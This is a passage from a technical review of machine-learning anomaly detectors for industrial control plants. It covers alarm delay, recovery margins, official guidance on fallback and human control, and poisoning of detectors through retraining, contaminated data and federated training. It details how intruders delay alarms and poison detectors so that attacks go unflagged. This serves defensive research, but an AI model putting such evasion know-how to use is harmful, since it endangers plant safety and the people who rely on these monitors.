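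The defence may add much more delay indirectly, because noise, cleaning or extra voters can raise the score of normal data. The engineer then has to raise the threshold to avoid more false alarms. If the threshold in this example rose from 0.002 to 0.004, the alarm would sound after 23 seconds instead of 11. The 12 extra seconds are 60 times the computing time of 1,000 passes. Studies should therefore compare detection delay, like recall, at the same false-positive rate.

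An attacker can also delay the alarm without avoiding it altogether. If partial concealment reduced the error from 0.0085 to 0.003, the alarm would sound after 32 seconds at the original threshold and never at the raised one.

Detectors that add up forecast errors can take longer still. In the earlier example for LIT101, an error of 0.5 a second triggered the alarm after 125 seconds, and an error of 0.2 would take 500 seconds. A slow attack may cause little damage in that time, so the delay is a problem only if serious damage can occur before the alarm.

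Computing can be a small part of the delay in a complete system. BALLAST took about 22 milliseconds on average to decide on an address change and install it, but 38.7 seconds to detect that an intruder was scanning the network and another 8.4 seconds to put the countermeasure into force. These figures are for network scans, which are slow by design, and would differ for an attack on a tank level.

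### Alarms that come too late

An alarm is useful only if the plant can still recover. Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, looked for attacks that a plant detects correctly but too late. They audited three test beds: a miniature factory, a chemical plant and a water treatment plant. The last two had simulated physical processes but real PLCs. Their software proposed attack scenarios, ran them and, after the alarm, carried out the plant's own recovery procedure.

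A fraction of a second can determine whether one of the water plant's tanks overflows. Its level is normally 80, the alarm sounds at 90 and the tank overflows at 100. In one scenario, the intruder makes the tank fill quickly just below the alarm level, and the level has reached 96 by the time recovery starts. The inlet valve takes about 3 seconds to close, during which the level rises by about 1.5 a second, reaching 100.5. Starting recovery a third of a second earlier would have been just enough to prevent the overflow, so even the 0.2 seconds for smoothing could matter.

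In 392 of 517 scenarios, the plant could not recover once the alarm sounded. In 222 of these, the recovery procedure was too slow or too weak. In the other 170, the procedure itself caused a new hazard, for example by venting more gas from a reactor than the equipment downstream could neutralise. When the alarm sounded, the median time left was 5 seconds in the factory, 18 in the chemical plant and 7 in the water plant.

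Abbas and colleagues then added two existing detectors and replayed the 392 scenarios. The detectors were SAIN, the state-aware rule checker from the same lead author, and a physics-based detector.

| Measure | Scenarios in which recovery remained possible, out of 392 |
|---|---|
| SAIN | 111 (28%) |
| Physics-based detector | 77 (20%) |
| Earlier alarms, limits on how fast equipment can change, and gradual recovery steps | 281 (72%) |

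The software searched specifically for scenarios that leave too little time to recover, so the percentages for the detectors don't mean that they miss most attacks or catch most of them too late. Two other attack generators, which were not designed to find such scenarios, produced 1,035 scenarios for the same test beds, and only 76 (7%) left too little time to recover. The audit therefore measures how the detectors cope with an intruder who understands the recovery procedure and uses up the margin before the alarm. Neither of the two detectors is a hardened neural detector, and there seems to be no published test of hardened detectors on such scenarios.

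The last row of the table suggests that changing the plant's alarms and recovery steps can achieve more than adding a better detector. The team applied all the changes together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the earlier alarms alone. They also warn that setting alarms too early can cause more false alarms.

The audit also covered a steam boiler in a working fertilizer plant, using 12 days of recorded data and a simulator. In the attack scenario it found, the detector raised the alarm and the recovery procedure started at once, but the water level kept falling until an independent protection system shut the boiler down. The intruder would have stopped production without damaging the boiler. The three test beds had no such protection system, so some of their failures would probably have been shutdowns in a real plant. After the audit, the fertilizer plant set its interventions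 to trigger earlier and added checks that its valves were responding.

### Official advice on delay, fallback and human control

Neither of the two main official guides sets a limit in milliseconds. NIST says the acceptable delay depends on the individual installation and that engineers must state timing requirements explicitly. It also says any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable, which in effect rules out an in-path detector that plant staff have not tested for delay.

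CISA and its partners distinguish between AI that takes part in control and AI that doesn't, and say that timing matters more for the first kind. Their advice includes:

- testing an AI system for delay before connecting it to a working plant
- sending data out of the control network to the AI system, so that the AI system has no lasting access to that network
- providing a fallback to conventional automation or manual operation
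- limiting the AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved

The first two points favour a detector that works on a copy of the data. The third matters most for defences that sometimes give no answer, as when smoothing abstains or live verification times out. In those cases, a plant could fall back on its rule checker and ordinary alarms. The guide also warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. In its worked example of an AI system for generator maintenance, false alarms must be rare and data collection must use no more than 80% of network bandwidth. It adds that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions.

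Keeping a person involved is hard when the margin is 7 seconds. NIST calls human oversight essential in most safety-critical operations, but accepts that people may be too slow for some timing requirements and that automatic controllers may be necessary. In the RISK audit, software carried out the recovery steps as soon as their conditions were met. An operator would first have had to read the alarm and judge whether it was real, and the added delay would probably have caused more scenarios to end in failure.

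NIST describes safety instrumented systems, which bring a plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit and are often independent of the control system. They can act within seconds without a learned detector or a person. The detector can then alert operators to slower attacks that leave time to check the alarm. This division works only if the safety system has its own sensors, because an intruder who falsifies a reading it shares with the detector could disable both.

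## What happens when the training data has been tampered with or the plant changes?

Tampered training data can teach a detector to treat a real attack as normal, and defences that act only while the detector runs can't undo this. Randomized smoothing and formal verification take the trained model as given, so they could certify its wrong answer. Retraining gives attackers another chance to tamper with the data, but a detector that is never retrained eventually raises false alarms on normal operation as the plant changes.

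### Why detectors need retraining

Industrial equipment drifts as it ages and degrades, according to the survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026). In smart factories, software updates and robot replacements also change the data, according to *Real-Time Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Industrial IoT Environments* (2026). CISA and its partner agencies list drifting process models among the main risks of using AI in industrial control.

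Sensor drift can badly degrade a detector within days. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) found that SWaT's chemical analysers had shifted by up to 18 standard deviations between the normal week and the attack recording, which they attribute to used-up reagents and fouled probes. Their detector's F1 rose from 0.27 to 0.756 after they removed the analyser channels and fixed a data-scaling fault.

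Because plants change, many systems retrain automatically on recent data that raised no alarm. An intruder who can falsify a sensor without raising an alarm can then add false readings to the next training set. *Learn to Adapt* (2022) warns that an attacker may also mislead the drift detector, the component that selects the data for retraining. Some systems adapt whenever the anomaly rate keeps rising, so a long attack might trigger retraining that makes the detector stop flagging it.

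### Poisoning a detector that retrains on recent data

Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, studied an attacker who falsifies one sensor's readings, which go to both the PLC and the detector. The attacker knows the detector's design, its settings and when it retrains. The detector retrains only on data that raised no alarm, so the poisoned data must not raise one either.

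They tried to hide seven SWaT attacks with two methods. The sequence length is the number of consecutive readings that the detector reconstructs together.

| Sequence length | Attacks hidden, simple method | Attacks hidden, gradient method | Poisoned stretches needed, simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 1 to 11 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 1 to 31 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 4 to 35 |
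| 30 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 5 to 39 |

An earlier study, *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), concluded that a similar detector strongly resisted poisoning on SWaT. The newer results are worse for defenders, but each of the newer detectors monitored only three or four channels. A detector that checks more related channels might be harder to poison.

Another test used a simulated chemical plant whose controllers react to false readings. The attacker aimed to force a shutdown without warning. Before poisoning, four attacks set off 276, 349, 73 and 133 alerts. After poisoning, three set off none and the other set off 71, all immediately before the shutdown, too late to help. The total number of alerts fell by 91%.

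Poisoning the simulated plant was difficult, however. The controllers responded to the false readings by changing other channels, which could raise an alarm, so the attacker needed a model to predict those responses. The attacker also needed a model to predict when the attack would succeed, which used data from 518 to 19,537 simulated runs per attack. An intruder without an accurate simulator could hardly collect that much data unnoticed. In many tests on artificial signals, the poisoned data also had to be several times larger than the original training set. Normal drift might undo the poisoning before the attacker finished.

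Changing the detector's design protected better against poisoning than changing its training algorithm. Poisoned data made for an autoencoder never hid the attack from a convolutional network in 70 tests. Some successful poisonings did carry over when only the training algorithm changed. The paper's text gives the share as 40% and 28% for the two alternative algorithms, but its table shows 13 and 9 of 16, or 81% and 56%.

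Kravchik and colleagues tested three mitigations:

- **A lower alarm threshold** meant that the attacker needed more poisoned data, and below a certain level the poisoning failed. On SWaT, they could cut the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 without adding false alarms. A plant that drifts more would have less room to do this.
- **A longer sequence** also made poisoning harder, at little cost. The average F1 on SWaT fell from 0.846 with a length of 1 to 0.824 with a length of 40. But when the researchers added all the poisoned data at once, without checking it for alarms, data made for a shorter sequence also worked against a longer one in 18 of 20 pairings.
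- **Two detectors with different sequence lengths**, either of which could raise the alarm, required 12 poisoned stretches instead of 3 or 5 for one attack on artificial signals, and 62 instead of 5 or 8 for a larger one. The attacker still succeeded both times.

### Attack records among the normal data

Training data can be poisoned without live access to a sensor, for example when someone changes the historian's records or an engineer mistakenly exports an attack period as normal data. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek and colleagues contaminated SWaT training data in three ways and retrained eleven detectors. They added randomly chosen attack records, added the attack records closest to the average normal reading, or added random noise to some of the normal records. The amount of contamination ranged from 1% to 10% of the clean training data.

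| Detector | What it measures | F1, clean training data | F1, worst contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent autoencoder | Error in rebuilding 30 readings in a row | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | How crowded a reading's surroundings are | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detector | Spread of angles to nearby readings | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding one reading | 0.87 | 0.57 |
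| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-closest training reading | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class support vector machine | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| PCA | Error of a linear reconstruction | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histogram detector | How rare each channel's value is | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Cluster-based detector | Distance to clusters of normal data | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Isolation Forest | How easily random splits isolate a reading | 0.73 | 0.73 |
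| Robust covariance | Distance from a centre that ignores outliers | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Randomly chosen attack records did the most damage. At 1% contamination, about 46 minutes of data at one record per second, they cut the F1 of the recurrent autoencoder and the three neighbour-based detectors to between 0.31 and 0.44. The attack records closest to normal usually did less harm at low levels, but by 10% they had ruined the neighbour-based detectors too. Random noise had little effect at any contamination level, though the test used only one fairly small noise strength.

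Simple detectors therefore resisted contamination best, but they detected fewer attacks to begin with. With clean training data, the Isolation Forest missed 42% of attack records and PCA missed 31%.

The test probably overstates the danger from accidental contamination. For most detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split the recording at random, so the attack records added to the training data came from the same attacks as the test records, often moments apart. A neighbour-based detector then finds a near-copy of the test attack among its "normal" data, much as it would if an attacker had planted the attack they planned to use later. An overlooked attack of a different kind might do less harm.

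The test was also too easy for the detectors because the team set every alarm threshold on clean, labelled data, which most plants don't have. Suppose the threshold is the 99.5th percentile of the error on the training data, as in Erba and colleagues' detector, and 1% of that data consists of attack records with the highest errors. The threshold then falls at the median of the attack errors, and half of the planted records no longer raise an alarm, even if the network learned nothing from them.

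Training methods that give less weight to suspicious records can help against tampering, but some overcompensate and cause more false alarms when the data is clean, as Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee (2024) note in *On the Role of Re-Descending M-estimators in Resilient Anomaly Detection*.

### Plants that train a detector together

A single plant has few recorded attacks and a narrow range of normal operation, so several operators may want to train one detector together. In federated learning, each plant trains on its own data and sends only its changes to the model's weights to a server, which combines them. The operational data stays private, but the server can't check whether a plant's data is genuine.

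Nijsse and colleagues simulated ten plants using ten slices of SWaT's normal recording, so real plants would differ from one another much more. An attacker controlled three of the simulated plants and trained the shared detector on selected SWaT attacks as if they were normal operation.

Plain averaging gives every plant equal influence. The alternatives limit each plant's influence, for example by taking the median of each weight change or discarding extreme values. They did not reliably stop the poisoning, because a change learned from false data can look like an ordinary one. Plain averaging, the median and a limit on the size of each change all accepted every poisoned contribution. FLTrust, which lost the least, compares each contribution with one the server computes from its own clean reference data.

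The team then added a check on the training data, using rules mined from normal operation, such as that a stopped pump passes no water and that a tank's level follows its inflow and outflow. A plant could take part only if at most 1% of its training records broke a rule. The attacker knew the rules and altered the false data to satisfy them where possible. These changes weakened the poisoning even when the data passed the check.

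| How the server combines contributions | Recall lost on the chosen attacks, in points | Share of loss removed by forcing the attacker to fit the rules | Share removed when the check also excludes plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 11.7 | 59% | 82% |
| Median | 6.2 | 50% | 68% |
| Limit on size | 8.2 | 75% | 92% |
| Discarding extremes | 7.0 | 59% | 77% |
| FLTrust | 2.2 | 47% | 63% |

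Across these five methods, the check removed 78% of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 97%. These figures cover only the runs in which poisoning caused a loss of at least one point, which were 5 to 13 of the 20 runs for each method. On average, the check excluded only 1.1 of the three malicious plants. It rejected no honest plants, but a limit of 0.5% would have rejected one, and a limit of 2% would have let nearly all the adapted false data through.

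The detector caught few of the chosen attacks even before poisoning. Over all 20 runs, its average recall on them was 19.8% when only honest plants trained it. After poisoning, recall was 13.3% with plain averaging and 18.6% with the check. The overall F1 stayed at about 0.77 throughout, so an operator who watched only that score would not have noticed the poisoning.

The check can only reject data that breaks a rule, and coverage was uneven:

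| Test bed | Rules | Attacks that break a rule | Share of attack records in those attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, narrow set | 5 | 12 of 35 | 10% |
| SWaT, wide set | 9 | 20 of 35 | 82% |
| WADI | 7 | 3 of 14 | 20% |

One ten-hour attack accounts for about two thirds of SWaT's attack records and most of the jump from 10% to 82%. The team widened the rule set after the narrow one missed that attack, so 82% is an optimistic estimate for new attacks. With the narrow set, excluding plants added no significant protection. WADI's coverage is low because consumers draw unmetered water, which prevents the software from finding reliable rules for the tanks.

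A plant can keep its data private by sending a cryptographic proof that its records satisfy the rules. Each proof took 12 seconds to compute. The proof doesn't show that the plant trained on those records, so a malicious plant could submit a proof for honest data and train on false data. The check also doesn't detect a plant that trains honestly and then tampers with its weight changes. A single operator who retrains on local data doesn't need the proof and could apply the rules directly to the stored records.

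### What each retraining undoes

Retraining changes the weights, and often the scaling and the threshold too. Much of the work behind the run-time defences depends on these.

| Defence | What becomes out of date | What the engineer has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Perturbed examples aimed at the old weights | Generate new ones while retraining |
| Learned screens and cleaning | The model of normal or falsified data | Retrain on current data and new falsifications |
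| Rule checkers | Rules about replaced or altered equipment | Check the rules against the new process |
| Randomized smoothing | The noise level and the threshold | Retrain with noise and reset both |
| Formal verification | Every proof about the old weights | Run the verifier again |
| Ensembles and model pools | Every member, and tests of how attacks transfer | Retrain and test the whole set |

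A smoothing certificate can cover a different physical error after the plant changes, even if its radius stays the same. Suppose a tank level has a standard deviation of 10 millimetres, so a certified radius of 0.72 covers one false reading that is up to 7.2 millimetres off. If a new pump doubles the standard deviation and the engineer rescales the data, the same radius covers 14.4 millimetres. But the added noise also doubles in millimetres and may hide small faults that the detector used to catch.

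A model that predicts normal data better may not detect attacks better. Shi and colleagues added a small trainable component to a forecasting detector for HAI, a test bed that combines power generation and water treatment. Its error on normal data fell by 27.3%. Average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds, rose from 0.573 to 0.593 with the old reference (the average and spread of errors in normal operation) but fell to 0.452 with a newly computed one. In another test, a threshold meant to flag 0.5% of normal moments flagged 2.19%. Each new version therefore needs its own test for false alarms and missed attacks.

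### The cost of waiting

An engineer can protect the training data by freezing the reference, but the plant may then change until the reference no longer describes it. On WADI, two of the detectors that Shi and colleagues tested had an AUC of about 0.45 with the original reference, which is worse than guessing. Regularly updating the reference raised both to nearly 0.8. But updates helped in only 4 of 15 combinations of detector and test bed, and for GeCo on SWaT they lowered the AUC from 0.887 to 0.518.

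Updates can do harm because they may add attack data to the detector's reference. With hourly updates, this happened during a ten-hour attack on SWaT, and one detector's AUC fell from 0.814 to 0.771. Pausing updates while alarms were frequent raised the AUC to 0.802, but pausing didn't protect another detector. Updating only where the errors had risen persistently gave an average AUC of 0.809 over the 15 combinations, compared with 0.751 for never updating and 0.759 for always updating. The team decided where to update after looking at each complete recording, which an operator can't do in advance.

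Sometimes a new threshold is enough, and the network doesn't need retraining. For one detector on SWaT, a threshold based on recent errors cut false alarms from about 80% of normal moments to 3.3% while catching 71.1% of attack moments. A patient attacker could still push this kind of threshold up.

A staged update runs the new detector alongside the old one before replacing it. If a plant retrains every week and watches each new detector for two weeks, the detector in service relies on data that is two to three weeks old. That may be acceptable for slow wear, but after a sudden change the old detector could raise false alarms for the whole two weeks. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends suspending anomaly decisions until retraining is complete, which would leave the plant without this detector during retraining. It also suggests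 scheduling retraining around known process changes, which would shorten that gap for planned changes.

Testing a replacement detector only on clean normal data would not expose the poisoning that Kravchik and colleagues studied, because their attacker also had to avoid causing false alarms on such data. The engineer should also replay a stored set of attacks and compare the new detector's recall on each one with the old detector's. If poisoning has made the new detector miss an attack, this comparison would reveal it only if the set contains a similar attack.
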